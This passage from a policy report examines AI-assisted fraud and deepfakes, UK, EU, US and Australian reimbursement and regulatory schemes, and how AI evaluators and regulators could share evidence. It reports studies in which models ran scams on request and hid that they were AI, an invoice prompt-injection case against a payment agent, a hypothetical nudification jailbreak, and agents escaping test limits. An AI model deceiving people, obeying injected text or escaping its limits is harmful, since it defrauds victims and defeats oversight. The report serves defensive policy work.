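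Several experiments have tested phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study about email. About 11% fell for them. This study counted real clicks, so it is better evidence than a survey. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people rated AI-written messages tailored to a particular recipient, and in 36.9% of 1,436 ratings they said they would open the link. On a 100-point scale of convincingness, messages with the most personal detail scored 7.6 points higher than those with the least. The gain is modest, but a model can add the detail at almost no cost.

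Those results cover only AI-written messages, so they don't show that AI beats a human scammer. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written phishing emails with real ones, using 70 participants. People who saw the real phishing emails rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails on average, while people who saw the AI-written ones rated them slightly less suspicious than harmless emails. The real phishing emails came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. They may be clumsier than average, since somebody had noticed them.

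In the experiment closest to the widow's case, which ran for seven days, Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that they would be getting to know two people by text. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a program built mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The program split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors, waited before replying and got in touch after long silences. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program succeeded with 46% of volunteers, or about ten people, and the humans with 18%, or about four. Volunteers also reported trusting the program more than the humans.

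The sample was so small that a few different decisions would have changed the result a good deal. The two partners also recommended different apps, a free app is much easier to agree to than a £20,000 transfer, and the human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice. Still, the volunteers thought the program was a person, and several became fond of it. A program that did nearly as well as a human scammer would be worth using if it cost less.

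A scammer also needs the model to cooperate. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten hosted models across 1,200 conversations on a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery. The researchers gave the models ordinary instructions, with no trick to get around their safeguards. Eight of the ten played the scammer in almost every conversation. Some models justified it by writing that they really would deliver the item. When a model played the scammer, the buyer paid 73% of the time. The buyers were models too, so this figure is weak evidence of how often people would pay, and is less useful than the finding that most models went along with the scam.

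### The UK institute's fraud tests

AISI seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and scams in which someone poses as a chief executive. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims. With advice from police and policy officials, they wrote two prompts for each stage, one that stated the criminal purpose and one that gave an innocent excuse, such as preparing a talk on security.

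Mai and colleagues ran 20,088 tests and used another model to score how usable each reply was, from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that could do the job almost alone. A score of 4 meant a criminal could use the material immediately. Of the replies, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Hiding the purpose raised scores by an average of 0.86 points, while general-purpose jailbreaks made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the current risk from text models was fairly small.

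They also tested two "uncensored" open-weight models, which other people had retrained to remove the safeguards. These models' replies scored 4 or more 22.5% of the time. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, attributes the most useful replies almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The study's own numbers seem to conflict with this. The two uncensored models appear to account for about one-fifteenth of the tests, so they produced only around a quarter of the replies that scored 4 or more (22.5% ÷ 15 = 1.5% of all replies, out of the 5.6% that scored that high). The others came from models that still had their developers' safeguards, some of them open-weight, and those developers could presumably have acted to reduce such replies.

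AISI's result and the romance experiment conflict less than they seem to. Mai and colleagues measured how much a model adds to what a criminal could find with a web search. A worker in a scam compound already has a script from his bosses, but he needs to talk to forty people at once in languages he doesn't speak. A model can therefore score poorly on advising criminals and still be very good at holding these conversations.

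The study has other limits, which Mai and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It covered only text, its prompts were fixed in advance, it relied on experts to judge what a web search would turn up, and its newest models date from 2025. AISI has not published a comparable test of cloned voices or fake video, although it lists realistic audio and video among its main concerns about crime, along with better planning and agents that act without supervision. AISI has also described analysing anonymised public records of how people use models for signs of misuse. It says that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods, so it may have tested voices privately, but unpublished results do not help a bank decide whether to trust a customer's voice over the phone.

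### What the loss figures count

On 3 September 2026, Report Fraud, the reporting service for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, published its first annual figures in *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*. Victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the year to March 2026, up from 193 the year before. Losses in such reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud made up the largest share, and victims commonly described fake videos of public figures.

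The 395% growth in reports has received more attention than the totals. Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) covered the FCA's November warning to consumers to check that investment firms were genuine. The "nearly 400%" appears to be the police figure of 395%, so it is probably not independent evidence of a surge.

The £9.6 million figure is also implausibly small. Mai and colleagues cite police figures of £106 million a year for romance fraud alone. If insiders are right that scam compounds use ChatGPT every day, scammers probably took a large share of that money through conversations that a model helped write. The victims had no way to know this, and a fraud report can record the use of AI only if someone noticed it, which becomes less likely as models improve.

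The FBI's figures have the same weakness. For 2025, its Internet Crime Complaint Center counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That is 2% of complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams was tied to AI, and notes the bureau's warning that the AI figures may be too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) goes further and treats the $893 million as a minimum.

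The number of complaints that mention AI may not be a minimum for fraud carried out with AI, because somebody who loses money to a fake "AI trading robot" may well mention AI even if the criminals wrote every word themselves. Even when a scam did use AI, AI may not have caused the loss. The widow might also have sent the £20,000 to a human scammer with a good script. To measure what AI added, investigators would need to know how many people the same gang would have defrauded without it, and they can't learn that from complaint forms.

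Even the category of the widow's case is uncertain, because it is both a romance scam and an investment scam. The IC3 brochure lists the two separately, at $929 million and $8.6 billion. Total losses are also of little help in measuring AI's effect. Gupta (2026), in *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention*, reports that Australians' losses peaked at A$3.1 billion in 2022 and then fell, before rising again to A$2.18 billion in 2025. Losses fell in the years when chatbots spread fastest, but AI may have made scams more effective during that time while banks and phone companies got better at stopping them.

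The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) seems right that criminal misuse of AI is well documented but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. A government that waits for a reliable figure for AI's share of fraud before acting could wait a long time. It may not need one, because a bank can stop a victim's transfer without knowing who or what wrote the scam messages.

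### Who bears the loss

If the widow lives in the UK, she will probably get her money back. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse people who were tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 a claim. Her bank and the firm that received the money each pay half. They can refuse if she was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself. She doesn't need to show that either firm did anything wrong.

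This gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious transfers, but costs the phone company, the social network and the model's developer nothing. In romance scams, gangs often persuade victims to buy cryptocurrency first, and a transfer to the victim's own account at an exchange doesn't qualify, even if she sends the money to the gang minutes later.

Another gap arises when a fraudster deceives an AI agent acting for the victim. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December 2026, Arzu Abbasova imagines a small business that lets an AI agent pay its routine invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent the job, so the rules on unauthorised payments don't apply. But the reimbursement rules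 cover cases where someone deceives "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived a piece of software, so the owner could be left without a right to a refund under either set of rules.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, assigns the whole loss to one party instead of dividing it. If the bank failed in its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts about transactions, it pays. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed in its own, such as filtering texts with malicious links, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The order is clear and gives both industries specific duties. But the framework covers phishing, in which criminals steal somebody's login details and move the money themselves, so the widow, who approved her own transfer, would get nothing.

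A Singapore law in force since July 2025 lets police order banks to restrict the account of a person who is about to send money to a scammer and won't listen to warnings. This is intrusive, but it suits romance scams unusually well, because victims often still trust the scammer after others have recognized the fraud.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more of the businesses that scams pass through. According to Gupta, since 1 July 2026 banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of up to A$50 million for each breach. The ACCC oversees the framework, while the financial and communications regulators handle the rules for their own industries. Libatique (2026), in *Scams Prevention Framework applications open for AFCA membership*, also lists a duty to report scams. The Australian Financial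 Complaints Authority (AFCA), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, takes on scam complaints under the framework.

An Australian widow would have to show that a company had failed in its duties, and she might have to choose among three. The bank could blame the social network for the advert, and the network could blame the phone company for the first text. In September AFCA and the telecoms ombudsman made an agreement on complaints that cross industries. Libatique (2026) writes in *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus* that it could change how they allocate responsibility for losses. Independent Australia's opinion piece *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement* objects that other countries have stronger refund schemes while many Australian victims still bear the cost themselves. The criticism is fair from the widow's point of view,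 but the Australian scheme, unlike the British one, gives a social network a financial reason to remove the fake advert.

American rules mainly target the impostor. Since April 2024, an FTC rule has banned impersonating businesses and government agencies, and it lets the FTC seek civil penalties and money for victims. The rule doesn't cover the widow's scammer because he pretended to be a private person. Even if it did, the FTC would have trouble collecting a penalty from a compound in Myanmar. Federal law on electronic payments mainly protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, so her bank would usually owe her nothing.

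| Scheme | Does the widow get her money back? | Who pays | Duty on the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement | Probably, up to £85,000 | The sending and receiving firms, half each | None |
| Singapore's framework | No, because she approved the transfer | For phishing, the bank or the telecoms company, in that order | None |
| Australia's framework | Only if a company failed in its duties | The company at fault | None, unless it also runs a service the framework covers |
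| US impersonation and payment rules | Probably not | The scammer, if the FTC can find one | None specific to fraud |

### A duty on model developers

The US and UK have both come close to giving AI companies a legal duty concerning fraud carried out with their products. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover people who pose as private individuals. The proposal would also have made it illegal to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer would use them for impersonation, and the agency asked whether this should apply to AI companies. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026, and it seems unlikely to do so soon after setting aside its order against the writing service Rytr. In the UK, ministers could use their new and apparently still unused power over AI services to make chatbot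 companies assess and reduce the risk that people use them for fraud.

The best argument for placing a duty on developers is that scammers already use the big commercial models. All 34 insiders named ChatGPT. Eight of ten hosted models ran an advance-fee scam on request, and Gressel and colleagues needed only one sentence of instructions to make a model hide that it was an AI. Developers could fix some of this cheaply. They are also well placed to notice a gang, since they may hold conversations that nobody else can read. Developers currently earn subscription fees from scammers and pay none of the victims' losses.

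A duty could also cover fraud in which no criminal uses the model. Abbasova describes how ChatGPT's answers to shoppers included copycat websites of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe chain whose own site had closed, so no one had to trick the shoppers into visiting. In such cases, the developer's product works as a search engine, and the developer can check the sites it recommends.

Open-weight models raise the first serious objection. One of the uncensored models in AISI's study was a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. If hosted models became stricter, a gang with its own technical staff could switch to a model like this, and the model's developer would never see the conversations. Synthetic speech would be no easier to control, since five of the six speech generators in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment were open source.

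Ordinary text is an even harder problem. Gressel and colleagues ran their romance scam dialogues through three widely used safety filters, and the filters caught none of them. A friend or a scammer might ask "Did you sleep well?", and the wording doesn't show which one is asking, so even well-made filters like these miss it.

A stricter filter would flag many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and that a filter catches 90% of scam conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 scams and flag 9,999 innocent conversations. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be scams. The others would include those of novelists, people practising a language and people who wanted help writing to somebody they liked. The company would have to read some very private messages to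 find the scammers.

A developer can look for patterns across conversations and accounts instead of judging each conversation alone. When a worker in a scam compound pastes in messages from dozens of strangers, asks for affectionate replies in four languages and connects through a VPN, and forty colleagues do the same, their accounts look very different from a novelist's. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, note that platforms already look for scams by examining accounts as well as content. The 43 specialists in their workshops expected AI to help attackers at first and defenders later. A duty to look for suspicious patterns across accounts would be much less intrusive than a duty to scan every message for romance, though gangs would adapt by spreading their work over more accounts.

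A scheme that made developers share the victims' losses, as British banks do, would be hard to run fairly, though some people will want one. A bank knows which payments went through its systems, but hardly any victim could show which model wrote the messages, or that a model wrote them at all. Developers that keep good records and cooperate with the police would end up paying, while those that keep no logs rarely would.

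A narrower duty has a better chance of working. It could require developers of hosted models to test whether their products will run a scam when somebody openly asks, fix the failures, look for accounts used by gangs, and act quickly when a bank or the police report one. It could also require voice-cloning services to get a recorded statement of consent from the person whose voice they copy. None of this would stop a gang that runs its own models, so banks would still need to catch the transfer. But it would take the cheapest tools away from gangs that haven't built their own, which the insiders' evidence suggests was most gangs in 2025.

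## What evaluators and regulators need to tell each other

Estimating how many scam messages a chatbot produces requires both an evaluator's test results and the usage figures that a regulator can demand. But by early December 2026, Ofcom and AISI did not appear to have published any agreement to exchange such evidence, and neither did eSafety and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

### What evaluators can send

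A confirmed safeguard failure is the most urgent thing an evaluator can report. The developer can often block a particular attack within days by adding a filter, although retraining the model takes longer. A regulator can then check whether the companies that use the model have fixed their products. The evaluator should share the exact prompts only with people who need them, because abusers could use them too.

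It may also want to keep some prompts from the developer. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from Canada's AI safety institute, which favours openness but would withhold sensitive test data and successful ways around safeguards. This is meant to prevent misuse and contamination, which happens when a model learns the test questions in training and then scores well without being any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the usual arrangements for outside testing are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' secrets.

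Evaluators can also warn regulators about new abilities. If a model could hold a phone call in a cloned voice, for example, banks and telecoms companies would need weeks or months to change their checks, so a warning before release would help them a great deal. This has already happened with hacking. After Anthropic's preview of its Claude Mythos model caused alarm in 2026, Ofcom (2026) worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief communications companies on what such models meant for their security. Ofcom's account of its AI work mentions no similar briefing about sexual deepfakes or companion chatbots.

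Testing methods are less urgent to share and usually less secret. Ofcom could use advice on how many attempts its chatbot audits need, though it already has some expertise. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that the regulator had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Ofcom's researchers have also tested how easily people can remove watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-made images, and evaluators might want those results.

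The guidance evaluators have published together is of limited use to a regulator. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best practice document from the international network of government evaluators, mostly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Ofcom would need all three to judge whether a chatbot is safe for a fourteen-year-old. Singapore's institute has written separately about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, which is closer to a regulator's job.

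### What regulators can send

Evaluators need to know how people are being hurt. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents by what had gone wrong. They found malicious use in 198 and a failure of safety guardrails in only 13. Public reports are poor evidence of how often safeguards fail, however. When a man uses a chatbot to make a fake nude image of a colleague, newspapers can describe what he did, but the company keeps the record of the filter's failure. Li and colleagues warn that guardrail problems may be underreported because companies don't have to disclose them. A regulator that can demand those records could produce a better count of guardrail failures.

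Complaints can also help evaluators decide which apps to test. Most of the incidents in the study harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as a woman shown in a fake nude. She has no account with the developer and may not know which model made the picture. If she complains to eSafety, its staff may notice that several victims describe the same app or the same style of image. An evaluator could then test that app without learning any victim's name.

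Regulators can also tell evaluators how people use a product. Some of this is public, such as Ofcom's November survey of children's chatbot use. Company records would be more useful. If they showed that distressed teenagers often exchange 300 messages in one sitting, a test that stops after ten would be nearly worthless, and the evaluator could find that out before spending money on it. France's evaluator advises its peers to decide, before testing, who will use the result and what finding would change what that person does next, and a regulator with an open case can answer both questions.

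No law sets a timetable for most of these exchanges. The timings below are suggestions based on how quickly the recipient could act on the information.

| Information | Sender | Who can act on it | How soon to send it | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed safeguard failure | Evaluator | The developer and companies using the model; the regulator if they don't fix it | Within a day or two | Working prompts, except from people who must reproduce the failure |
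| New ability | Evaluator | Regulators, banks and telecoms companies | Before release if possible, otherwise within weeks | Technical details of unreleased models |
| Testing method | Evaluator | The regulator's researchers | Before the next audit | Questions a developer could train its model on |
| Incident pattern | Regulator | Evaluators, who can test for it; developers | Within days if it is spreading | Details that could damage an open investigation |
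| Complaints | Regulator | Evaluators and developers | Monthly, or at once if lives are at risk | Names, contact details and intimate images |
| Evidence of use | Regulator | Evaluators designing tests | Before testing begins | Identifiable conversations and trade secrets |

### Legal limits on sharing in the UK and US

The *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner and Ofcom* (2026), signed on 6 and 7 May, describes what information the two British regulators may pass to each other. Under section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, Ofcom generally cannot disclose information about a particular business that it obtained through its powers, unless the business consents or an exception applies, and breaking this rule is a crime.

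Several exceptions cover the ICO. Ofcom may disclose information to help certain bodies carry out functions that Parliament has given them, and a 2014 order extends this to the ICO's work on data protection. Data protection law also lets Ofcom give the ICO any information it needs to do its job, despite restrictions in other laws.

AISI is in a weaker position because ministers created it without legislation, so it has no statutory functions. Ofcom may disclose information to help with its own work, so it could probably show AISI a company's records to get advice on an investigation, but probably not to help AISI plan its research. To share information for research, Ofcom could ask the company's permission, or combine figures from several companies so that they reveal nothing about any one company.

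The Online Safety Act separately restricts when Ofcom can disclose information that came from the intelligence services or relates to them. AISI works closely with security officials, so it would need to keep such material out of any warning it expected Ofcom to pass on to an app company.

Personal data is a practical problem as well as a legal one. Before the ICO gives Ofcom information about identifiable people, it has to consider whether an anonymised version would do. A table of complaint numbers is easy to anonymise, but a teenager's chats with a companion bot are hard, because she may name her school, her friends and her doctor. People who knew her could still recognise her after her name was removed. Regulators could instead send evaluators a description of the conversation, or an invented conversation in which the bot fails in the same way.

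US law creates a similar obstacle. The FTC can share confidential business information with law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. The federal evaluator is part of a measurement agency, so it probably could not see the seven chatbot companies' answers to the FTC unless the companies consented.

What evaluators can share is limited mostly by their promises to developers. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* mentions a possible information-sharing programme between OpenAI and AISI, and a shared aim to "deepen knowledge across government". Ofcom is independent of government, so that phrase may not include it. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises closer exchange with AISI on models' abilities and emerging security risks. AISI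 does not appear to have published the detailed confidentiality terms on which it sees unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell whether it could warn Ofcom about one.

National security is a good reason to restrict some results to a small group. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that the UK institute and the EU's AI Office work separately on tests involving sensitive security threats, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information into what the two institutes should share with other evaluators, what they should withhold and what they should judge case by case. National security would rarely justify withholding a finding that a model can turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. If AISI restricts every result as tightly as one about biological weapons, Ofcom will miss warnings that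 AISI could safely have shared.

### Confidentiality and serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU has written more of this into law. Everyone who applies the AI Act must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, and may request only the data they strictly need. These rules do not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The Commission can also share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU under an arrangement that adequately protects it. Ofcom would fit that description more easily than AISI, which ministers have said is not a regulator.

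The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers that follow the voluntary Code of Practice accept deadlines for a first report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

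- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

A teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could fall under the ten-day deadline. But the family may not find the chats for months, and the company may dispute that its model played any part. The rules fit the other harms less well. Many image models are too small to count as a systemic risk, so their developers have no duty to report. It is also unclear whether a widow's stolen savings count as harm to property. Even when the duty applies, it does not guarantee that a report reaches the national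 coordinator investigating the same chatbot under the Digital Services Act.

The UK's position is less clear. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's approach.

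A British reporting rule that covered only escaped agents would do little for victims of deepfakes, scams or harmful chatbots. These harms usually affect people one at a time, so a useful rule would also require a report when many small cases have the same cause. For example, a company might have to report a single weakness that had produced 100 intimate images, even if no single image met the definition of a serious incident.

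### Who already has an agreement with whom

The published agreements mostly connect regulators with other regulators, and evaluators with other evaluators or with developers.

In Britain, four regulators meet through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body founded in 2020. Its members are Ofcom, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Mondaq (2026). The forum's 2026/27 plan, published in April, includes research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of how regulators manage those risks (DRCF, 2026). AISI is not a member, but because the forum is voluntary, its members could presumably invite AISI to meetings without waiting for Parliament.

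Ofcom and the ICO work unusually closely and even share an office. Their May agreement provides for regular meetings and names a contact on each side. They also agreed to consult each other before passing on the other's information or using it in enforcement. The same rule would be sensible for AISI, which could then object before Ofcom used one of its findings against a developer. The agreement isn't legally binding, so it can't override the limits on disclosure, but staff can use it to check which exchanges are lawful. Without that guidance, officials may refuse to share information where wrongful disclosure is a crime.

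Australia's eSafety made a similar agreement with the country's privacy regulator on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner and Office of the Australian Information Commissioner signed a memorandum* (2026). The agreement covers age checks and emerging risks to privacy and safety. eSafety's *Australia and Ireland deepen international cooperation on online harms* describes another agreement with Ireland's media regulator. Niamh Hodnett, Ireland's online safety commissioner, chairs the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. Ofcom has recently joined workshops on AI in that network.

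Evaluators have their own network, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was later renamed to refer to measurement, evaluation and science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the UK's new role as coordinator. The network has done some work relevant to consumer harm. A joint exercise in 2025, described in the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested AI agents on problems that included fraud.

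Under an agreement of 25 May 2026, the British and Australian evaluators are to share information about models' abilities and risks, develop good testing practice and do joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says they may also exchange staff. Ofcom and eSafety, the two countries' online safety regulators, are both investigating AI products, but neither the British announcement nor the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) mentions them. The Australian institute was still being set up at the time, so a link with eSafety may follow.

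Ofcom's June account of its AI work describes "knowledge exchange around shared interests including AI safety" with AISI, which is the nearest thing to a link in Britain. This shows that their staff talk to each other, but not whether AISI would tell Ofcom about a weakness in a particular company's product, or how quickly. Ministers also tend to describe AISI's audience as the government. In April the AI minister told MPs that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them and that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Regulators also need that evidence if they are to do most of the regulating.

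The EU needs such an agreement less because the Commission supervises both the models and the largest platforms, although it can't freely use information it gathers under one law to enforce the other.

### An alert about twenty apps

A written agreement would matter most when an evaluator finds the same failure in many products. Suppose that AISI has extended its misuse tests to images and is testing a model that one developer supplies to twenty image-editing apps. Testers use photographs of consenting staff and find a prompt that makes the model produce a nude picture in 180 of 200 attempts. They then try the prompt in five of the apps. Three return the picture, and the other two block it with their own filters.

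A second tester should first repeat the result, which might take a few hours. AISI should then alert the developer within a day and ask which companies rent the model, since the developer has the customer list. On the same day, it should send a shorter notice to Ofcom, and also to the ICO because some of the apps may be outside Ofcom's powers.

The Canadian institute's advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a good basis for deciding what to include. It recommends stating the purpose, the methods, the exact system tested and the uncertainty of the results, and withholding details that would aid misuse. Recipients here might get the following.

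| Contents of the alert | Developer | Ofcom and the ICO | App companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result: 180 of 200 attempts, so a true rate of roughly 85% to 93% under the same conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results for each app | Yes | Yes | Its own only |
| Working prompts | Several examples | Only to staff who will repeat the test | A description detailed enough to build a filter |
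| Prompts saved for retesting | No | No | No |
| Nude pictures from the test | No | No | No |
| Deadline and a named contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right deadline depends on how many people already know the trick. Suppose 200 attempts a day on the unprotected apps use it. At a 90% success rate, they would produce 180 pictures a day, or about 2,500 over 14 days. If the wording had spread on a forum and 20,000 attempts a day used it, the total would be about 252,000. Complaints to Ofcom, or usage figures it can demand from the apps it regulates, could show which case is closer to the truth.

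Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, offers a useful precedent. It normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, but only seven if attackers are already using it. An image filter should take less time to change than an operating system, so a reasonable rule would give the developer 14 days to fix the filter before an evaluator publishes a way around it, cut to two if Ofcom or the ICO found signs that people were already using the method. Temporarily switching off edits to photographs of people would count as meeting the deadline.

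After the deadline, AISI would test the model and all twenty apps with the saved prompts. If it used only the examples it had sent, the developer could pass by blocking those exact words. Ofcom would ask the companies behind the apps within its powers what they had changed and whether they had updated their risk assessments, and the ICO would follow up with the rest. The ICO expects new powers to help. William Malcolm, one of its directors, told the joint committee in February that the ICO would soon be able to require an independent technical report at the company's expense.

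AISI should also describe the failure to other evaluators, who could check whether other models had the same failure. A month later, Ofcom and the ICO would tell AISI whether complaints had fallen. If they hadn't, people might have found a new wording or moved to an app that used a different model. AISI could then publish a summary without the prompts.

If the model were open-weight, the app companies and any site distributing the model would need the alert as soon as the developer did. AISI might have to withhold the prompts indefinitely, because old copies would stay in use.

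### Whether companies would stop volunteering access

The developer in this example might never again give AISI access to an unreleased model. This is a serious objection because AISI could lose more than it gained. The same companies let AISI test whether their models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government might reasonably accept some secrecy about image filters to keep that access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow.

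However, confidentiality does not guarantee access. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, eight major developers agreed to let AISI check their models before launch. A year later, the Canadian news site The Logic reported that AISI had struggled to get access to them, even though it could not punish anyone. There seems to be no direct evidence of how developers would respond if AISI shared some findings with Ofcom, so both sides of this argument are guessing.

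The objection is weakest for products already on sale. AISI does not need a developer's cooperation to open an account with a public image app, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok. It could therefore report failures in public products to the regulators immediately, as in the example above, without revealing anything it had learned in confidence. Developers might still resent this, but refusing AISI access to their next model would not stop it from testing the current one.

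Findings from unreleased models need more protection. AISI could at first tell the developer alone, and inform Ofcom only if the developer released the model without fixing the problem. Developers would have to agree to this before testing began. The delay would pose little risk to the public, because nobody outside the company and its testers could use the model in the meantime.

AISI and Ofcom could also limit how Ofcom used what it received, for example by agreeing that Ofcom could treat a finding as a reason to investigate but would collect its own evidence before fining anyone. American aviation has a stronger version of this protection. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Removing names would not work as well for AI, because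 only a few companies make the leading models and Ofcom could often guess which one was involved. A promise about penalties could still work if it didn't protect a company that knew about a failure and didn't fix it.

If developers withdrew anyway, Parliament could make access compulsory. The business committee's November report lists the lack of legal powers to examine models as another of its ten gaps. Compulsion would end the threat of withdrawal, but it would also change what AISI received. A law can require a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it can't easily make engineers speak candidly about which part of the system worries them. The EU's AI Office already has such powers, and its experience will provide early evidence of how much this limitation matters.

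## Competing plans for who should lead

Better sharing of evidence would help under any arrangement, but some public body still has to act first. One plan would have existing regulators lead, with evaluators advising them. Another would give evaluators legal power over models before release, and a third would have a single AI authority both test and enforce. A fourth would let companies sell chatbots only if they are safe, as with toys and kettles.

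The plans differ in who acts first, who can compel evidence, who answers to victims, how much they can do about open-weight models, how many staff they need, and how much delay they cause.

### Regulators lead and evaluators advise

Britain already roughly follows this plan, which ministers chose deliberately. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to a policy of governing AI where people use it, or, in the words of a 2022 government paper, regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". In that paper, the government asked existing regulators to concentrate on high risks and to prefer guidance to new burdens. Ministers had taken a similar course on online safety, proposing a new regulator in 2019 but then giving the job to Ofcom, an existing one.

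The plan makes sense because harm often depends on how a model is used. An image model that can make a fake nude of a colleague can also remove a lamp post from a holiday photograph, and a regulator that examines the app can see which use the company built it for. Regulators also already have lawyers, legal powers and the ability to take cases to court, which a new body would need years to acquire.

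The government's own 2021 AI strategy listed some drawbacks, including contradictory rules and overlapping mandates. For these three harms, gaps have been a bigger problem than overlaps. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". Very few rules applied to developing, fine-tuning, hosting or selling it, and regulators were short of resources.

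Ministers can fill gaps by extending existing laws, but this makes the laws harder to follow. The Online Safety Act already covers at least 100,000 services by the government's estimate. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, expects chatbots to need their own rules. He would rather the law set objectives and let companies choose how to meet them. That approach suits chatbots because a rule that children's accounts must not get sexual role-play would still apply after a redesign, while a rule that depends on whether the chatbot searches the web might not.

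The plan's worst feature is delay. Regulators usually act after complaints arrive, and Ofcom's Grok investigation had run for almost eleven months without even a provisional decision.

### What the UK evaluator should examine

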